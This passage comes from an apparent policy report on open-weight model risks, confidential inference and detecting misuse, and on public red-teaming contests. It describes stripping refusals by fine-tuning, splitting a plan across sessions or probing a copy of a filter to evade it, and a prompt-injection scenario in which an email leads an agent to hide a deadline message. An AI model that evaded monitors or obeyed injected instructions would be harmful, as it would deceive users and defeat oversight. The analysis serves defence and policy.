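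Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

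The test is a good model for others because it assumed an attacker with OpenAI's own training tools, which few real attackers could match in 2025. But OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. The second comparison also concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do, so it doesn't show that the total risk is low. The decision to release the weights was permanent, but the test used only the methods Wallace and colleagues had in 2025. By 2028 people will have better ways of improving a model, and they will be able to use them on the same weights.

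Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less of it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the multi-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and significantly reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. They count it among the methods that can build more durable safeguards into a model. The main drawback was that the filter also removed many harmless documents.

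Filtering does not always work so well. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues' finding that a filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, and note that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons. So far, the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes material on an entire field of science, but not when it removes a narrow topic or is intended to shape behaviour, such as a model's willingness to refuse. A likely reason is that a few examples can change a model's behaviour, but an attacker who wants to restore a missing field has to train the model in that field. Models can also infer information that no single training document contained.

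Even perfect filtering of the training data affects only what a model learns from that data. A user can still give the model a document or let it search the web, as Wallace and colleagues did in their biology test. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find or takes long study to apply.

Hacking is a harder case than biology because finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an open question. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, provides some evidence. The company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises while trying to preserve general coding skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting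 software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The released model still did better than its predecessor.

The filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, a larger effect than is apparent from the scores. But an attacker can usually try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two tries with the filtered model would succeed 1 − 0.19² = 96% of the time, more often than a single try with the unfiltered version. Attempts at the same problem are not really independent, because the filtered model may be unable to solve some problems however often it tries. Even so, a reduction of this size seems more likely to slow attackers than to stop them.

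### What open-weight models can do in tests

Government institutes' published tests of open-weight models have focused on hacking. AISI used several simulated networks and 70 short tasks, which range in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. The best documented network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on that network.

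In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It got further than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 never reached the top level, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

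GLM-5.3 went further in August. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model.

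Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. The table shows Anthropic's figures beside those from the joint government test.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": average step reached, out of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Best American models: 28.5 | UK AISI / CAISI |
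| ExploitBench: flaws turned into the most powerful kind of attack, out of 41 | Kimi K3: 0 | Best models: 20 on average | UK AISI / CAISI |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | Anthropic, in Vonk |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | GLM-5.2: 0%; GLM-5.3: 4% | Claude Opus 4.6: 0%; Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic, in Vonk |

The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance, so GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on this test. This does not show that it matched the best closed models, which had improved since April. It may also be weaker than Mythos Preview on other tasks. Barry found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on Epoch AI's broader index. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that lag puts it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview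 appeared.

The lag may matter less to a would-be attacker than these comparisons suggest. The government testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public cannot do. An attacker the companies would refuse must choose between a guarded closed model and an unguarded open one, and the open one may well be more useful for hacking even if it is half a year behind.

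Success in a simulation also overstates what a model could do to a well-run organisation. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route that its designers built in. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

One of Anthropic's tests was closer to real conditions because its target was real software instead of an exercise with a planted solution. A researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The experiment was isolated and harmed nobody.

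### Harm that has occurred

The clearest documented misuse of open models is the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. This misuse illustrates the loss of all four powers, because no developer can refuse these users, see what they make, repair their copies or take the models back.

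There is less evidence of harm from text models. Researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and the thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face show demand for models that do not refuse requests. But people want such models for many reasons, and the existence of these models does not show how much harm people have done with them.

Serious cyberattacks with open-weight models remain unproven. In the 7 October blog post *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) relates Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert, who wrote *Open Language Models*, thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

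By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that marked, in Lambert's view, the point at which the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert is writing about AI in general and does not trace the wave to an open-weight model. A disclosed flaw is also not an attack, and more disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do. Lambert takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warns that the industry was often hacked long before AI could help hackers.

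The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence that a model hasn't been misused when the model is open than when it is closed. If somebody uses a closed model in an attack, the company may find the conversation in its records. Z.ai has no records of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, so investigators may never learn whether an attacker used it. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover and explain it. The tests are good reason to expect serious misuse, but as of late October 2026 nobody had shown that it had happened.

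### What decentralised training would add

Companies chose to publish today's leading open-weight models, and they could have chosen not to. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, Moonshot filtered its training data, and Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Governments can also influence such decisions. Baptista reports that in October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws.

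Decentralised training could supply open models without depending on a company's decision to release them. If each participant holds the full weights, as in Covenant-72B, any one of them can publish the model, so a single cautious developer can no longer keep it private. People who fear that companies will stop sharing their models see this independence as the main benefit. It would also mean that nobody could be relied on to test a model before release or to withhold it. For now this adds very little risk, because the networks' models are years behind those that anyone can download from Moonshot or Z.ai.

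The other effect is on regulation. Some rules apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the thinking behind these rules the "Big Compute" paradigm. If powerful models require enormous data centres, regulators have only a few developers to watch, and the size of a planned training run warns them early of what a model might be able to do. Governments can also find, count and cut off access to chips and data centres because they are physical.

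Kembery expected a "Proliferation" paradigm to undermine these assumptions. In it, capable models are smaller, easier to improve after training, more often open, and sometimes trained across scattered computers or without the authorities' knowledge. Kembery bases part of this argument on efficiency, citing an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At 8.4 months, the reduction over five years would be about 140-fold. Kembery also cites an estimate that the cost of training falls 1,000-fold in five years. A fixed threshold would then correspond to a more capable model each year, and models as capable as those once above it could later fall below it. Kembery concedes that progress in shrinking models might level off.

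If training also moved out of large data centres, regulators could be less certain of finding every developer by monitoring those centres. They would need other sources of information, and Kembery suggests paying more attention to algorithms, data, information security and decentralised computing itself. Rules based on computation would still cover the largest developers, who are also likely to reach any new dangerous capability first.

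Two years later, Kembery's forecast has only partly come true. Open-weight models are within months of the frontier, but decentralised training is far behind it. The best open models are also large. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as being in the 3-trillion-weight class, which fits the Big Compute picture better than the one Kembery expected to replace it.

A common reply to worries about proliferation, made by Kryś and colleagues, is that running a downloaded model at scale takes scarce hardware, usually in data centres that governments can reach. At one byte per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights needs 3 terabytes of memory. That is roughly the capacity of sixteen B200 GPUs, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. A criminal group serving thousands of customers would need many times more GPUs.

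A single attack needs far less hardware than mass use does. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. With Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 it cost about $85. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $46,000, which an organised gang could afford. Smaller models don't need a data centre, and Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best models by a year or less. Scarce hardware therefore delays the spread of a capability and limits how widely people can use it, but it doesn't reliably exclude a determined attacker.

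### What a delay is worth

Defenders benefit when they get a capability before attackers do. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before an open-weight model lets anyone search for the same flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the defenders had a head start of less than five months.

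How much such a head start is worth depends on how quickly people make repairs. Suppose defenders find all the flaws at once and fix half of the remaining ones every h months. After a lag of L months, the share still open to attack is

(1/2)^(L/h).

If h is two months, 12.5% of the flaws remain open after a six-month lag and 25% after a four-month lag, so losing two months would double the number of targets. If h is twelve months, as it might be for hospital equipment or old factory systems, 71% remain open after six months and 79% after four, so the length of the lag makes little difference. The benefit of finding 10,000 flaws comes when the people who run the affected systems install the repairs.

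AISI warns that defenders may have less time than before. It measured lags of four to seven months for the mid-2026 models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. However, it tested only two recent models and cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a different method, so it does not confirm or refute the trend.

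Developers can also delay a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. If defenders fix half of the flaws every two months, they would fix about 16% of them in two weeks. The early access was probably more valuable than the work on safety controls, because anyone can remove safeguards from a downloaded model, while repairs to other people's software last.

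Moonshot has adopted a similar rule and says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule would prevent an open-weight model from being the first to reach a new level of hacking ability, so closed models would always give some defenders a head start. But the rule lets Moonshot publish a capability as soon as a closed model has it, even if only a few trusted organisations can use that model. A fixed waiting period after the closed model appeared would protect defenders better.

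Delaying the release of an open-weight model by a few months helps less in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but developing and producing a vaccine or extending the screening of DNA orders takes much longer. h is therefore large in the formula, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model matters more than delaying its release.

Delay also has disadvantages for defenders. Programmes such as Glasswing help the organisations that a company selects, which are unlikely to include every small hospital or volunteer software project. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let many more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. However, those organisations receive the tool on the same day as attackers and usually have fewer people to use it. Casper and colleagues list staged release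 among the open technical problems. In a staged release, a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change its plans before it publishes the weights. If each stage admitted more of the smaller organisations, they would also get some head start over attackers.

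## Private use and the detection of misuse

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse only if it can read users' prompts. Since 2024 several companies have launched AI services that process prompts inside enclaves, where the company cannot read them. This gives the same privacy to a patient asking an embarrassing question and to somebody planning a cyberattack.

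### One request through two services

When a user asks an ordinary chatbot service about a medicine, their device encrypts the question and the provider decrypts it on arrival. The provider controls both the hardware and the software, so it can then read everything, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services. If the provider rents its servers, the cloud company might also read the question by examining the machine's memory. Copies can also be stored unintentionally. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a machine that distributes incoming traffic and logs thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault.

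WhatsApp instead handles some AI requests through Private Processing. Its owner, Meta, describes the system in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and, at greater length, in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). The table shows who can read the question at each step.

| Step | Ordinary service | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| The device sends the question | Only the user | Only the user |
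| The question crosses the internet | Nobody | Nobody; a relay run by another company, Fastly, sees the user's internet address |
| It reaches the provider's gateway | The provider | Nobody; Meta sees an encrypted message and an anonymous credential |
| The model answers it | The provider, and perhaps the cloud company | Only the software in the enclave |
| A safety filter checks it | The provider's software, and staff if it flags the question | Only the software in the enclave |
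| Afterwards | Anyone with access to the provider's logs | Nobody; the enclave deletes the text |

Before sending anything, the device checks the enclave's attestation against a public log of approved software. For some features, later messages go straight to the enclave, so Meta can see the user's internet address but not the text. These protections depend on the enclave resisting attack, and Meta, which runs the data centres, would be well placed to carry out the physical attacks described earlier.

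### What private services record and check

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It has no general-purpose log. Only structured records that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a server, and the server deletes the user's data after answering. Its five core requirements cover privacy and outside verification, but not misuse. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements for a 2026 extension to Google's data centres. The extension handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software. The lack of a requirement on misuse matters more as models become more capable.

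Meta first used Private Processing for message summaries and writing help. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which extends the system to whole conversations with its chatbot. Text logs leave the enclave only if they match patterns that Meta has approved as free of user data, and the other exports are mostly error records and counters. WhatsApp head Will Cathcart said the chatbot will decline or redirect certain lines of questioning (Quartz, 2026).

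*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes two safety checks that still run inside the enclave. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) can also trigger a refusal. Repeated attempts to get round these checks can lead to a temporary block. Meta never learns of the refusals. It also hides from itself the amount of traffic between the model and any classifiers, because that might reveal a classifier's result. Users can report a conversation to Meta, but someone misusing the chatbot has no reason to.

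Incognito Chat also does not retain a conversation after the user closes it. An attacker could therefore divide a task among ten sessions, and the filter would check only one-tenth of the plan at a time.

Smaller companies offer private chat too. heise online's *Confer* describes a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, that runs its model in an enclave and leaves users' keys on their own devices. Marlinspike has since agreed to bring this technology to Meta AI. Tinfoil sells a chatbot and a programming interface that run open-weight models, including Kimi and GLM, and says it cannot see the prompts. A host that cannot see prompts cannot monitor how customers use its models, so it offers a misuser both expensive hardware and secrecy.

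Anthropic has published research on private inference but has not released a finished service. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a system in which one server decrypts and prepares the prompt, then encrypts it again for a small trusted program that feeds it to the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats the secrecy of the prompts and the secrecy of the weights as independent goals. An enclave can protect the weights from theft even if the company running the service decrypts the prompts first. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay, lists better protection of the weights as one reason for AI companies to adopt private services. Protecting the weights is a good reason to use enclaves, but it doesn't require a company to stop monitoring its users.

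### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities into other models.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Other agents registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

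Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The attackers also stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other victims.

A filter that checked only one message at a time might have blocked the request to rewrite the malware. It would have been less likely to catch the other requests, because honest people also register web addresses, sort email and search apps for exposed passwords. The choice of targets and the sequence of tasks over several weeks made the purpose clear. Requests made with the stolen key even came from an innocent customer's account.

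Some patterns of misuse appear only when a company compares accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would hardly be unusual for a busy programmer.

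In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of such accounts was higher, because the analysis included only cases with enough detail to study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents seven named cases, including two scams and four covert influence operations. Influence operations are also hard to recognise from one message, since each post may look like an ordinary opinion.

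These reports show what monitoring can find but not how much it misses. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and in several of them the attackers stole data before Anthropic stopped them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

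Providers also do not always act on what they can see. Christakis and Swire mention the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, in which OpenAI controversially failed to refer a user to the authorities. The company now faces wrongful-death suits.

Records are also useful when the first warning comes from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. If a partner reports a suspicious account, investigators can read its history and look for related accounts. The operator of a stateless private service would have no stored conversations to read.

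### Filters, proofs, credentials and statistics

Four measures might restore some of the ability to detect misuse without letting the provider read prompts. The table compares the misuse each could detect with what ordinary monitoring can detect.

| Measure | One openly harmful message | A plan spread over one user's separate conversations | A plan spread over many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | Usually | Often | Sometimes |
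| Filter inside the enclave | Usually | Only if the enclave remembers earlier conversations | Only if it also compares users |
| Proof that the filter ran | Same as the filter | Same as the filter | Same as the filter |
| Credentials with usage limits | No | Only very heavy use | No, but they can make each account costlier |
| Aggregate statistics | No | No | They may show a surge, but not who caused it |

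A filter inside the enclave has to work without human review. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and the filter flags 90 of those along with one in every thousand harmless ones. It flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, or about 111 for every malicious one it catches. In an ordinary service, staff could review the flagged conversations and clear most of them. Inside an enclave nobody can read them, so the filter must either refuse all 10,000 or be made more lenient and miss more malicious ones. Christakis and Swire also expect safety to improve more slowly, because developers cannot study the conversations in which the filter failed.

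Attestation can prove that the filter ran, provided the filter is part of the software that the chip measures. Anthropic has suggested also having the trusted program run the model only if a safety classifier has signed the request. Then even an employee who controlled the surrounding servers could not skip the check. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip, but it would be much slower. Neither method shows that the filter's decision was correct.

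Users also need to know that the filter doesn't secretly report them, so outsiders must be able to inspect the software around it. But an attacker with a full copy of the filter could test prompts privately until one passed. A provider could therefore publish the code that handles the verdict, but only a fingerprint of the filter's weights. Someone must then check the public record. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's verification logs in May 2026 and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 not set up at all. This casts doubt on the checking at that time, but it isn't evidence that Meta could read anyone's chats.

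Anonymous credentials let a provider limit use without learning who sent which prompt. Apple's version relies on blind signatures, which the small RSA example earlier can illustrate. Anyone can cube a number and keep the remainder after division by 33. Only the provider knows how to reverse this, by raising a number to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder. The result serves as a signature on that number, because anyone can cube it, keep the remainder and get the original number back.

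1. The device picks a serial number, 2, and a random number, 5. It cubes the 5, which leaves 26, multiplies by 2 and sends the provider the remainder, 19.
2. The provider checks that the account is entitled to a credential and signs the 19, which gives 13.
3. The device divides out the 5. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 20, since 5 × 20 = 100 leaves 1. The result is 13 × 20 = 260, which leaves 29.
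4. The device later presents 2 and 29 with a prompt. The provider cubes 29, gets 2, accepts the credential and refuses to accept serial number 2 again.

The provider saw 19 and 13 when it knew the account, and 2 and 29 when it received the prompt. Without the random number 5, it cannot connect the two pairs. It can still decide how many credentials each account receives and require proof of identity before issuing any. Meta's credentials have a similar purpose, but each can be used a limited number of times instead of once.

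A volume limit would have done little against the campaign that Anthropic described. At 100 prompts per account per day, 24,000 accounts could have sent all 16 million prompts in a week. Checking identities before issuing credentials would probably have helped more, because the campaign depended on fraudulent accounts. Neither measure would identify an attacker who has one genuine account and uses it moderately.

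The enclave could report aggregate statistics, such as how many requests it refused in each category per day, with random noise added. A sudden rise in refused requests for malware might reveal that a new method of attack was spreading, and the provider could then strengthen the filter. But the noise added to hide each person's contribution would also hide a lone attacker's. Thousands of coordinated accounts might noticeably raise the total, but only if the filter recognised their requests, and the provider still wouldn't know which accounts to close. Meta's current design seems to rule out even these counts, since it prevents Meta from inferring what the classifiers decided.

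To detect a plan spread over several conversations, the software has to store them. Apple and Meta delete everything so that there is no history to steal. But many users want a chatbot that remembers them, and Christakis and Swire raise the possibility of adding memory inside the sealed environment. A misuse filter could use the same memory and withdraw an account's access without showing anyone its conversations. Finding coordinated accounts would take a much larger store of many users' histories, which would be a more attractive target for thieves. Sealed memory seems the most promising way to detect the misuse that monitoring now catches, but it would give up part of the protection that deletion provides.

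### The case for private use

People ask chatbots about their health, debts and legal troubles, and a provider's promise not to look at the records does not bind others who might obtain them. Privacytutor's newsletter article *The Signal Creator Just Launched an AI That Can't Read Your Chats* reports that a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. Criminals who steal an administrator's password may get the same records.

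The danger is greater for users whose government is hostile to them. Anthropic's threat report describes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. A government that wants such a system would also want to know who had asked a chatbot how to evade censorship or leave the country. A provider that holds no readable conversations cannot hand them over. Apple and Meta also design their systems so that they cannot direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. To spy on one user, a government would have to compromise the system for many, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

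Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, defends the loss of human review as the right trade-off. Christakis and Swire see the dispute as part of the long argument over encrypted messaging, in which they think police exaggerate how much encryption hinders them. Investigators can still obtain location records, device data and much else about a suspect. This is a good answer when there is already a suspect, but a weaker one for the cases in the threat reports, where monitoring may be how anyone first notices a group.

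Chatbots also differ from messaging services, which carry words between two people, because a chatbot's provider supplies one side of the conversation. The provider therefore has more responsibility for what the chatbot writes, but it can prevent some harm without reading conversations, by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Companies have another, less admirable reason to prefer private chat. Christakis and Swire point out that lawsuits often depend on what a provider knew, and that a provider which cannot read conversations knows less. They conclude that accountability would have to move to the design of the model and its filters.

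The risk added by private use depends on the model. If a model is no more capable than one that anyone can download, a determined attacker already has a private alternative, and the service mainly saves them the cost of hardware. The state-linked group in Anthropic's report used a monitored closed model despite having other options, perhaps because it worked better. Hiding prompts from the provider is therefore most dangerous for abilities where closed models are still ahead, such as advanced hacking. A company could require monitored access for those abilities and offer private chat for most other purposes.

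Red-teamers have their own reasons to want privacy. A developer who reads a tester's prompts can train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying fault, or can close the account of a tester whose findings might embarrass it. In a private service the developer sees neither the prompts nor who sent them, so it would also struggle to give a known tester a better-behaved model than everyone else gets. But the filter cannot distinguish a tester from an attacker, so it will block many of the tester's questions, and a usage limit may cut the test short. The developer also learns nothing from the test until the tester reports the fault.

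## What outside testers find, and the access they need

The case for letting more people test AI models rests on four claims: outsiders find faults that a developer's own staff miss; a larger and more varied group of testers finds more faults; their findings reach someone who can act on them; and that person can repair the model. All four matter because a fault that testers find but nobody repairs is useful mainly to attackers.

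### Faults that developers missed

Outsiders found the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update using only the released product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many other faults that outside researchers found in released models. Some safeguards had weaknesses in languages with little training text. Researchers also found that customers could use a company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards without the company noticing.

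A company's safety team may be too small and not diverse enough to anticipate what users around the world will do. It also has an interest in good results, and outsiders can rarely reproduce its tests. An independent test is therefore useful even when it only confirms what the company said.

These examples show that insiders miss some faults, but not what share they miss. Companies seldom publish the faults they found and fixed before release, so outsiders cannot calculate that share.

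### What public contests have found

The largest public tests are contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Many concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent messages, and the attacker's email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

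*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a follow-up in late 2025. The two contests' success rates are not directly comparable, because in the follow-up an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

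| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring contest, participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had listed. In the follow-up, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their outer filters.

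The low success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 is a good reason to make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, a small team that makes 100 of them has a 61% chance of finding nothing, in which case it might well report that the model is secure. The contestants made about 12,000 attempts and broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

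It is harder to tell how many different faults the contestants found. Dziemian and colleagues observe that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, which could mean that plenty of faults remained or that people kept reusing tricks that worked. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers sorted the attempts by technique into 27 strategies. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer distinct weaknesses, and their steady growth is little guide to how many new weaknesses another thousand testers would find.

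Repetition can also make the results less useful for fixing a model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and the other produced 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried attacks that neither copy had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. Human contestants are similarly tempted to repeat themselves if prizes depend on the number of successes, as some prizes did in spring 2025. Paying more for new techniques would be a better incentive, and the researchers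 built a tool that rewards its attacker in this way.

Testers' skill seems to matter more than their number. A few contestants disproportionately influenced the late-2025 results, and attacks on strong models were much more informative than attacks on weak ones. The 44 attacks in the organisers' collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the collected attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

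It is hard to know in advance who the best testers will be, which is one reason to invite the public rather than hire a few experts. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, recalls that the best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan invites its top contestants to do further testing. It also runs private contests, sometimes using models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. An open contest may therefore be as useful for finding testers as for finding faults, and it lets a company vet people before giving them access to anything dangerous.

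About 15,000 people joined Gray Swan's online community when the targets were mostly chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The contests have nevertheless become regular. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 offered in a larger one that ran until 2 November 2026.

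Automated testers may take over part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announces a model trained to attack the company's other models, because existing red-teaming had become a bottleneck. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), calls the model state of the art after a comparison that included attacks written by people in the 2025 contest. The paper judges the model's attacks to be diverse based on "qualitative inspection", which is weak support given how often other tools produce repetitive attacks. Machines can search for variations far faster than any crowd could, but OpenAI still needed human attacks for its comparison, and people will probably remain useful for finding new kinds of attack.

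All of this evidence comes from simulated tasks in which a successful attack hurts nobody. Gray Swan does not ask the public to get instructions for a pathogen out of an unguarded model, which would be reckless. The contests therefore support letting anyone search for hijacking and rule-breaking, but they provide much less evidence about testing for the most dangerous knowledge.

### Which access reveals which faults

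Contestants only need to send text and see what the agent does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits need more access than this, and they set out which tests each kind of access allows. The table adapts their scheme.

| Access | What it can reveal | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | That a failure exists | GPT-4o's flattery | Whether untried prompts would also cause failures |
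| Fine-tuning | Abilities hidden behind refusals | OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss | What better training methods could bring out |
| Weights and internal values | Failures that people would hardly find by typing, and sometimes their cause | Attacks developed on an open model that also worked on GPT-4 | Much of what a large model computes |
| Training data and documents | What went into the model, and what the developer knew | Child abuse material in public training sets | How the finished model behaves |

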